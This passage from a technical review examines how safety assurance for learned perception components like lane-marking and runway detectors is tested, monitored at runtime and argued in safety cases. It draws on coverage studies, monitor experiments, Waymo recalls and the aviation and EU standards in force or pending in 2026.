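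*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives two reasons why this approach fails for neural networks. The better one is that no requirement specifies the weights. Also, since nearly every weight takes part in processing nearly every image, executing the network's code reveals nothing about unwanted behaviour. The paper's other reason, a lack of determinism, is misleading for a detector with fixed weights, which can give the same output every time for the same image.

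*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons activated above *t* / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Different thresholds may explain why *DeepXplore* reports only 58% to 84% coverage from 10,000 handwritten digits, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%.

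Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two that steer cars, and checked whether suites with higher coverage found more failures. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive relationship, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The failures were adversarial examples, so the study doesn't directly measure how well coverage finds shortcuts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial examples, not from coverage.

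Newer measures have other problems. Neural Coverage (NLC) uses the variance of neuron outputs and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop adding tests.

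Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo?* that, for language models, inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage did track simple kinds of diversity in most of their configurations, so it has some use for checking whether a test suite is too uniform.

Even a perfect measure of neuron coverage would miss the road-edge shortcut. Code coverage finds unwanted code because the tests don't run it. But the road-edge detector uses its shortcut in almost every test image, so the neurons involved are active and count as covered. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) similarly argues that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

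### Accepting, rejecting and deciding when to stop

Delseny and colleagues left two questions open: how to identify behaviour that training has added, and what to do with it. The searches above only partly answer the first. For the second, the 2021 certification survey offers the useful idea that requirements can come from the intent for the system or from the component's own behaviour.

For the road-edge detector, the team could accept the cue where the paint is mostly gone, provided the detector marks the line as inferred. Where the paint is intact, the team could reject the cue by adding a requirement that the reported line move by at most 0.05 metres for each metre of change in shoulder width. On the bridge, that would limit the error from this cue to about 0.14 metres. The shoulder experiment would then serve as the test for the requirement, and shoulder width would become an attribute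 of the ODD.

The team then collects images of roads without shoulders and retrains. If it trains ten copies and keeps the one that does best on the bridges, it needs different bridges for the final test. The new detector may also have learned another cue, such as a guardrail, so the team has to repeat the searches.

The second question from Delseny and colleagues is about the criteria for ending the loop. Stopping when the last search found nothing is a weak criterion because a poor search also finds nothing. A team can measure how well it searches by planting cues, as Adebayo and colleagues did. One group trains detectors with hidden shortcuts, and another group looks for them without knowing what they are. If the searchers find eight of ten, their true success rate could still be as low as 49% at 95% confidence, and real shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones.

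A second criterion uses the failures that remain. The team lists every known cause of failure, then collects 60 new, independent failures from ordinary driving. If all 60 have a cause on the list, unknown causes account for less than 5% of failures with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. If the detector fails on 0.5% of images, unknown causes affect at most about 1 image in 4,000, and collecting the 60 failures takes about 12,000 independent images. The reviewers must not invent a cause after seeing a failure, and the count starts again whenever the model changes. The bound limits only how often unknown causes occur in the driving sampled and doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

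Neither criterion shows that the specification is complete. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) argue that analysis of a trained network will always miss some undesirable properties, and that the estimate of the remaining risk must allow for these. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, not that no such scenarios exist. A team can therefore stop revising when the estimated risk is below a limit it set before the search began. If it sets the limit afterwards, it will probably choose one that the remaining risk already meets.

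## Watching for conditions outside the domain after deployment

A team that tests its lane-marking detector only inside the ODD learns nothing about how it performs in snow, which the example ODD excludes. Suppose the tests show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and 1% of the frames in ordinary driving come from outside the ODD. Then:

failure rate in use ≤ 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × p_out

The tests put no upper limit on p_out, the failure rate outside the ODD, so the team has to assume it could be 1. The total failure rate could then be 0.011, eleven times the tested rate. The test evidence therefore applies only if the car has a runtime monitor, a mechanism that recognizes when the car leaves the ODD and stops it from relying on the detector.

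### Three kinds of monitor for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check and describes one of each kind, built for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions against written rules. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted landing cone.
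- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. Theirs measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme by the standards of the training set.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network itself is failing. Theirs records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in training, groups them, and draws a box around each group. In operation, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

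The first two run before the network and the third runs after it. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the data contain no weather records, so the ODD monitor checks only the cone.

The images come from LARD, the runway dataset that Cappi and colleagues checked against an ODD. Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% of its 12,212 training images that lay inside the cone. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, reports a false one, or draws a box that overlaps too little with the true one.

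The comparison of monitors uses three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right but the monitor rejects. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
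|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors remove about half of the errors, but mainly by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%. A pilot would still get a wrong answer on 17.7% of the accepted images, barely less than without any monitor. Only the OMS monitor does clearly better than chance by itself.

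Each of the three kinds of monitor catches 20% to 23% of the errors, and together they catch 48%. Dario and colleagues take these nearly additive gains as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. The gains support only the weaker claim that the monitors are close to unrelated, since three unrelated monitors with those rates would catch 51% between them.

These measures somewhat underrate the ODD monitor, which is meant to show when the test evidence applies. It should reject an image from outside the cone even if the network gets that image right. The network got most of these images right, with an error rate of 22% outside the cone and 20% inside.

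In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths, leaving the position data unchanged so that the ODD monitor could not react.

| Corruption | Images with errors | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Errors caught by OMS monitor | Availability cost of OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 100% | 12% | 67.9% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 6% | 18.4% |
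| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% | 27% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 16% | 13.4% |

The OOD monitor caught every error in mild noise because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including the two thirds that the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That argument is less convincing for noise, since a camera that becomes slightly noisier with age would disable the function permanently. The monitor rejected about as many images with medium frosted blur as with no corruption, so it apparently did not detect the blur. The OMS monitor was weakest in severe noise, where the network also performed worst, and caught only 6% of the errors there.

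The OOD monitor is deliberately simple, and better ones exist. But the paper concludes that availability with its monitors is too low for safety-critical use.

### Recognising conditions from the camera image

A car can check some parts of the example ODD without the camera. A rain sensor measures rainfall, and a map gives the radius of the next bend. The condition of the road markings is harder to check, because the car needs another vision system to tell whether a line is worn.

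In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tried using vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction, to watch for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). Such a model needs no training for the task, so engineers can add a condition to the ODD by adding its description. The test set has ten images of each of 232 conditions, a list the researchers based on ISO 34503 and extended.

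| Model | Recall, all conditions | Road markings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions, even though people had picked images that showed them clearly, mostly by day. Llama 4 Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and local damage, and Molmo-72B had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o's recall was 0.40 with a plain list of conditions and 0.73 with five separate instructions, one per category, on what to look for and how to reason. Asking it to identify the type of road first and then only the conditions that fit that type lowered recall to 0.22, because a mistake in the first step ruled out the right answer.

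The test can't measure how often the models report a condition that isn't there, because each image has a label for only one condition. On Mapillary Vistas, a public dataset with fewer and more obvious categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, but 18% of its reports were false. The researchers also chose the instructions using the same images they used for the comparison. Ten images per condition are too few to estimate recall precisely, since a model that recognises all ten could still have a recall as low as 0.74.

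All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better. Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a stand-alone monitor in the car, but good enough for work such as checking a route in advance, where people can review the results. A lane-marking team could more immediately use such models to find recorded drives that show a condition missing from the ODD.

### Why most alarms can be false

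Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the frames from outside the ODD and wrongly flags 5% of those from inside it. If 1% of frames come from outside, 10,000 frames give the following counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the ODD | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. The monitor is still useful because it reduces the share of outside frames among those the car relies on from 1% to 0.05%. Raising detection to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 91%.

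At 100 frames per second, this monitor would wrongly flag about 18,000 frames an hour, and the car cannot hand control back to the driver each time. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms to about 1 in 8,000 frames if they were independent. But false alarms, like detector errors, probably aren't independent, so the team has to measure false alarms per hour on recorded drives.

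Waiting for more frames also delays the warning. The York requirements allow a dangerous position error to last 1.43 seconds, and both the monitor's delay and the car's reaction have to fit within that time. A detection rate per frame doesn't show whether they do. One percent of an hour is 36 seconds, which could be a single stretch of roadworks. A monitor that missed the first 1.8 seconds of that stretch and flagged the rest would have a detection rate of 95% and still be too late.

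### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Recalls in 2026 by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how such problems appear in the field. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a driver. On 11 and 19 April, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

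Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which is in effect a runtime monitor that triggers a response.

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. NHTSA's notice for this recall, number 26E086, records a software update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting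 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it did so because the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions.

Waymo filed the closed-lane recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November, along with a second recall about police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the hand-signal update on 6 November. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

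NHTSA's report on the June recall, as amended on 2 July, establishes what the cars did, when, and what Waymo changed, but not why the cars did it. The field for the cause is blank, and the defect description says that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation points to planning and the second to perception. The report also doesn't say whether construction zones were inside the ODD. If they were, the driving function failed at something it was supposed to handle; if not, the cars failed to detect that they had left the ODD.

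Another recall comes closer to separating the two explanations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. In that case the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a monitor with perfect detection would not have helped.

### Tracing a failure to its source

An engineer with the recordings can investigate an incident in more detail than a reader of recall reports can. For example, the engineer can replay the drive through the software with the closed lane marked by hand. If the simulated car still enters the lane, better perception alone would not have prevented the incident. If it stays out, the engineer can look for why the software did not recognise the closed lane.

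For the lane-marking detector, the possible sources are as follows.

| Source | Typical sign | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The detector met every requirement and the car was still in danger | Nothing says that yellow temporary lines override white ones | Write the requirement and revise the labels |
| ODD | No attribute describes the condition, or the car left the ODD unnoticed | Roadworks | Add the attribute, or exclude the condition and monitor for it |
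| Data | The ODD includes the condition, but examples are few or wrongly labelled | All images of worn, wet bends come from one road | Collect or relabel images |
| Model | The data are adequate and the detector still fails | It locates the line from the road edge | Retrain or change the design |
| Rest of the system | The detector's output was right | The conversion to metres assumes the wrong camera height | Repair that part |

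It makes sense to go through the table from the top because retraining cannot fix a missing requirement. If nobody has decided which lines count at roadworks, adding more images of them only gives annotators more chances to disagree. A failure can also have several sources, which in the roadworks case include at least the requirement, the ODD and the labels.

The hand-signal collision could belong in more than one row. If the requirement was to obey any officer the car can see, the car may have met it, and the requirement was wrong. If the requirement was to keep obeying until the officer gives a new signal, some part of the software failed to retain an instruction that still applied. A monitor that checked each frame separately might not have flagged anything, since intersections without a visible officer are common.

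### Drift and gaps present from the start

Drift is a change in the conditions the component meets, or in the right answer for them, after the team has collected its data. For example, a windscreen gets scratched, a city replaces its street lamps, or a road authority changes what a paint colour means. With a gap, the condition already existed when the team collected its data. For example, German roadworks had yellow lines before anyone trained the detector.

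A gap and drift can look the same in a list of incidents. If a fleet doubles in size, a gap produces twice as many failures even though the roads have not changed. Engineers should therefore compare failures per kilometre driven in the relevant condition, a rate that stays roughly constant for a gap and rises with drift. They can also run the current detector on recordings from the time of release, and if it fails on those too, the fault is a gap.

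Updates are another source of new failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. It covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The start date suggests that an update introduced the fault, though the range may only reflect the versions that Waymo examined. Drift is also an unlikely explanation for the closed lanes, since freeway construction is not new.

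Monitors that check one frame at a time are poor at detecting drift. If average brightness shifts by a tenth of the standard deviation between frames, almost every frame stays within its limits. But the average of 10,000 independent frames varies a hundred times less than a single frame, so the same shift is ten times the standard error of that average. The team should compare whole months of driving with the distribution it specified, using a measure of effect size such as Cramér's V rather than a significance test.

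Comparing new images with earlier ones does not reveal a change in the right answer. If an authority changes the meaning of yellow paint, the images look the same and only the labels are out of date. The team therefore needs to label a new random sample at intervals and follow changes in road regulations.

### What to recheck after a change

How much evidence a change invalidates depends on what the evidence was about.

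| Change | Evidence that can stand | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels or new test data, same model | Proofs that do not use the labels; results for unaffected slices | Data coverage and proportions; test results for affected slices |
| Retrained model | Requirements, ODD and data checks, if these are unchanged | All tests of the model, robustness results, proofs, searches for shortcuts, checks of the deployed version, and monitors |
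| Wider ODD, same model | Results for the old conditions | Hazards, requirements, data and tests for the new conditions and their combinations with old ones; monitor limits; overall failure rate |

Retraining requires more work than any other change because it can alter any behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues' seed comparisons showed that even a new random seed changes many individual answers. A better average can therefore hide new failures. If the old detector fails on 50 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 45, and only 20 of those failures are shared, the new detector has corrected 30 failures and introduced 25. The team should look at those 25 before releasing the new detector. The monitors also need new limits, because the OMS monitor's boxes describe the old network's internal values and the OOD monitor's limits describe the old training data.

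A small extension of the ODD can require a lot of new evidence. Adding light snow to the example ODD, on roads that are wet but not white, creates 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 new combinations. Supporting a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 for snow in each of the four light conditions takes 4 × 2,995 = 11,980 independent images without a failure. Documents outside the engineering file may need revision too. After California approved a wider ODD for Waymo in November 2025, the company submitted a new passenger safety plan to the state's Public Utilities Commission (*Advice Letter 0004*).

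The team also has to check in the field that the correction worked. Eight incidents occurred in the 37 days to 6 November, about one every four and a half days. If incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would have needed 14 days without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and 139 days to conclude that it had fallen to a tenth. Waymo would actually have needed longer, because several cars often entered the same closure. After the June update, 98 days passed between the return to freeways and the start of the period that the November recall covers.

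Waymo's school-bus remedy shows why a completed update is not enough. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

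## Judging the whole body of evidence

By the time a team wants to release its lane-marking detector, it has requirements, labelled data, test results, perhaps some proofs, and records from its monitors. An assessor, who may work for the company, a testing laboratory or a regulator, has to decide whether this evidence shows that the component is acceptably safe.

### Claim, argument and evidence

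Paterson and colleagues describe a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

Suppose a team runs its detector on 2,995 images of wet, unlit roads and finds no failure. That result is the evidence for the claim that the detector fails on at most 1 in 1,000 such images. The argument is that the images are independent, that they come from the kind of roads the car will use, that their labels are right, and that nobody used them to improve the detector. If the labels turn out to be wrong, the result no longer supports the claim. An assessor therefore has to examine the argument at least as closely as the result.

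Many teams draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They break the main claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each. In attached boxes, they record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for dividing the claim that way. This makes the assumptions easier to find and challenge than they would be in a test report.

### The six stages of AMLAS

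AMLAS, the University of York's method, provides a template argument for each stage of the work.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model correctly translate those on the component | Expert review or simulation |
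| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data requirements with reasons, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers did not use | Independent tests, and proofs where possible |
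| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements in the finished system | Platform checks, integration tests and monitoring |

Stage 1 assumes that an earlier hazard analysis found the right requirements, so the assessor has to check that analysis separately. In stage 2, engineers simulate the vehicle with a component that only just meets the requirements on the model and observe how the vehicle behaves. This would be a good test of the York lane-marking figures, because it would show whether a car stays in its lane when its detector has an accuracy of exactly 0.889.

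Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with their stop-sign detector. Some of its evidence does not support the claim it belongs to:

- The data must include every viable combination of the listed weather, lighting and sign conditions. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. That corrects a shortage of one condition but doesn't show that the combinations are present.
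- The data must contain equally many examples of each sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife signs are rare, so the team merges them into one class. The classes are then balanced, but the individual signs are not.
- The signs must be ones found on UK roads, but the images come from Germany. The team removes the signs that the UK doesn't use. The remaining images still show traffic driving on the right, so many signs are on the wrong side of the road for a British car.

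The example is illustrative, but a real file could contain the same mismatches even with a complete checklist. An assessor should compare the wording of each claim with what was measured.

Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, pedestrian braking and wildfire alerts. These cases show that people can follow the method, but not that it leads to safer components. Clinical use of one application, a decision aid for prostate cancer, revealed a hazard the designers had missed. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to return to the hazard analysis behind stage 1. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics for the requirements, how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

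### A short case for the lane-marking detector

The main claim might be that, within the example ODD, the detector is wrong no more often and for no longer than the lane-keeping function can tolerate. Six smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Strongest challenge | Sign that the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are valid | A derivation from the hazard that an outsider can repeat; simulations of a detector that only just meets the limits | The team chose limits that its model already met | The simulated detector meets every limit and the car still leaves its lane |
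| The ODD is adequate | Attributes from hazard analysis, road manuals and crash reports; a search of recorded drives for conditions that fit no attribute | Nobody listed temporary lines | Failures cluster in images whose listed conditions look easy |
| The data are adequate | Counts of separate places and drives for each combination; audited labels; separate counts of real and synthetic images | The images are near-copies, or their labels share one mistake | Expert relabelling changes which requirements the detector passes |
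| The model meets its requirements | A sealed test set; results with confidence limits for each slice; robustness tests; searches for shortcuts | The model finds the right line for the wrong reason | The reported line moves when only the shoulder changes |
| The deployed version is equivalent | The same tests on the vehicle's processor, with differences inside a stated margin | Agreement on test images doesn't cover the images between them | A difference exceeds the margin |
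| The car respects the detector's limits | Drives across the edge of the ODD, with the time from crossing to response; false alarms per hour | No monitor looks for a condition that nobody listed | The car relies on the detector outside the ODD without an alarm |

The team should fill in the last column before it sees the results, since it is tempting afterwards to explain a bad sign away.

For the first claim, the National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Disagreement is probably more informative, because two teams from the same company may both forget temporary lines and still agree.

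The lower rows of the table can look sound despite a mistake near the top, such as an ODD with no attribute for temporary lines.

Small doubts also add up. If an assessor gives each of six claims a 95% chance of being true and the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If no two claims can be false together, it is 70%. To be 95% sure of the whole case however the doubts are related, the assessor needs to be more than 99% sure of each claim.

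If a claim fails, the team can sometimes continue the project by narrowing the ODD to exclude the conditions in which the detector fails.

### How much a backup can help

The team may need less evidence about the detector if the rest of the car guards against its errors. Suppose the car may act on a wrong line position in at most 1 in 1,000,000 independent situations. If the detector works alone, the team needs about three million independent test images without a failure. Suppose instead that the car has a second source of lane position and acts only when the two agree. If each is wrong 1 time in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1 time in 1,000,000. The team would then need only about 3,000 independent images without a failure for each source.

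The saving depends almost entirely on the errors being unrelated. Let *p* be the failure rate of each source and β the share of its failures whose cause also makes the other fail. Then:

probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both sources fail together about 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit at this β, each source would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and the team would need 300,000 images for each.

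To measure β, the team has to observe failures of the detector. If it collects 60 independent failures and the backup works in all of them, β is below 5% with 95% confidence. But even with a β of 5%, the detector and the backup would both fail 1 time in 20,000. The team therefore also has to argue from the design that the two share no cause of failure, which is hard to show.

| Backup | What it shares with the detector | When both can fail |
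|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on the same images | Camera, training data and labels | Roadworks where annotators marked the white lines |
| Conventional line finder with an edge filter | Camera and visible paint | Worn paint, spray or a dirty windscreen |
| Satellite positioning with a lane map | The permanent road layout | Roadworks where the map and the detector both follow the old lanes |

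At roadworks, the map and a detector that follows the white lines could both indicate the same wrong lane, and the car would then assign that lane a higher confidence. This could happen even though the map needs no camera and so looks like the most independent of the three.

Output limits instead reduce the harm a wrong output can do. If the controller never moves the car sideways within its lane faster than 0.3 metres per second, a centred car following a false line takes about three seconds to move the 0.95 metres to the lane's edge. That gives a monitor or the driver time to react. But the limit does not help when the car steers too little. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the tightest in the example ODD, a car that continues straight ahead at 31 metres per second drifts 0.95 metres in one second.

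The National Academies recommend that a system act more cautiously when its perception is uncertain. A car, for example, could slow down. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses contingency management and run-time assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted backup, but concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in safety assurance and certification.

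According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. That seems right, because if a team relies on a backup, its safety case also has to cover the backup, the switching logic and their independence.

### Standards and laws in December 2026

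| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Safety requirements, data and assurance arguments for AI in road vehicles | Numerical limits for a particular component |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as information, without binding requirements | Properties, risk factors and methods for AI in safety functions | Which evidence is sufficient |
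| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469; users should confirm which parts ISO has published | Intended to turn the guidance into requirements | Depends on the final text |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not yet a rule | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Application to each aviation domain |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of learned components in aviation | Levels A and B, and learning during operation |
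| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but its duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Quality of training, validation and test data | Measures and thresholds |

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, and the second also needs additional methods. No methods are known that would make the standards sufficient for the third. A lane-marking detector probably belongs in the second class, so the team and the assessor would have to agree on the additional methods.

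None of the new aviation rules is final. EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual domains. That proposal had not appeared by September.

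ED-324 is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target date, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the end of December, with the supporting use cases due in June 2027. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and only up to assurance level C, so a team could not use it for a runway detector whose failure would be catastrophic. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

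Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. "As far as possible" is realistic, but it means an assessor has no number to check. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review) delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the first part of the Act's list of product laws. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the European Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying some of the high-risk requirements.

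The laws for vehicles and aircraft are in the second part of the list, so Article 10 does not become directly binding on a car's lane-marking detector or an aircraft's runway detector on either date. The Act's data requirements apply to these products through their own safety rules, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's way of doing this for aviation.

The amendment also took machinery out of the directly applicable regime. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, point out that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into the machinery rules. They describe a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record showing whether the fault was in the sensor or the training data. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot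 replace legal protection.

### Process records or measured properties

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics: agreement with the expected outputs, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error in use, confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and coverage of the valid inputs by the data.

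The seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support the FAA's concern, because copies of a network trained by the same process behaved differently under stress tests. An assessor who audited only the training process could not have determined which copy was better.

How far a measurement can be trusted depends on how it was produced. The development log therefore has to show how many versions the team tried on the test images, who labelled the images, and whether the developers had seen them. Tests also cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as the most critical functions need, which is why standards for conventional aircraft software rely so heavily on the development process.

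The FAA's list defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the ODD. This definition leaves out failures inside the ODD, such as when a detector that uses the road edge fails on a bridge. The list's first characteristic is agreement with the data, so checking for it doesn't reveal wrong labels.

The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, with requirements set at system level. They also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a detector that may miss 9% of lines, "correct" can only mean that its measured performance is within its limits.

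Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has already used both kinds of evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance after submitting the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. This is a weak precedent for camera perception because the network replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers had a written function to compare it with. The network's function was also at level D, and a pilot made the decision.

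It seems best to base the claim about the model on measured properties and to use process records to show that the measurements are trustworthy. If a process record is missing, the assessor should ask which measurement becomes less trustworthy as a result. Even a complete set of process records should not replace a missing measurement.

### The gap the National Academies found

The National Academies' 2025 findings give two reasons why neither kind of evidence is sufficient yet. Safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but learned components have significant error rates because sensors miss things and learning is statistical. The data that specify a component are also always incomplete, so safety depends on the model behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples, and some learning algorithms do not reliably produce models that do.

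Engineers cannot check some assumptions before release. To estimate how well a monitor detects new kinds of object, they hold some known kinds back from training and test the monitor on them. The estimate is valid only if future novelties resemble the kinds held back. Neural networks make new objects harder to detect because they tend to learn only the features their training task needs, and a new object may differ from known ones in other features. The National Academies therefore want teams to continually find novelties in operation, collect data on them and retrain. After each retraining, engineers must also re-examine much of the safety case.

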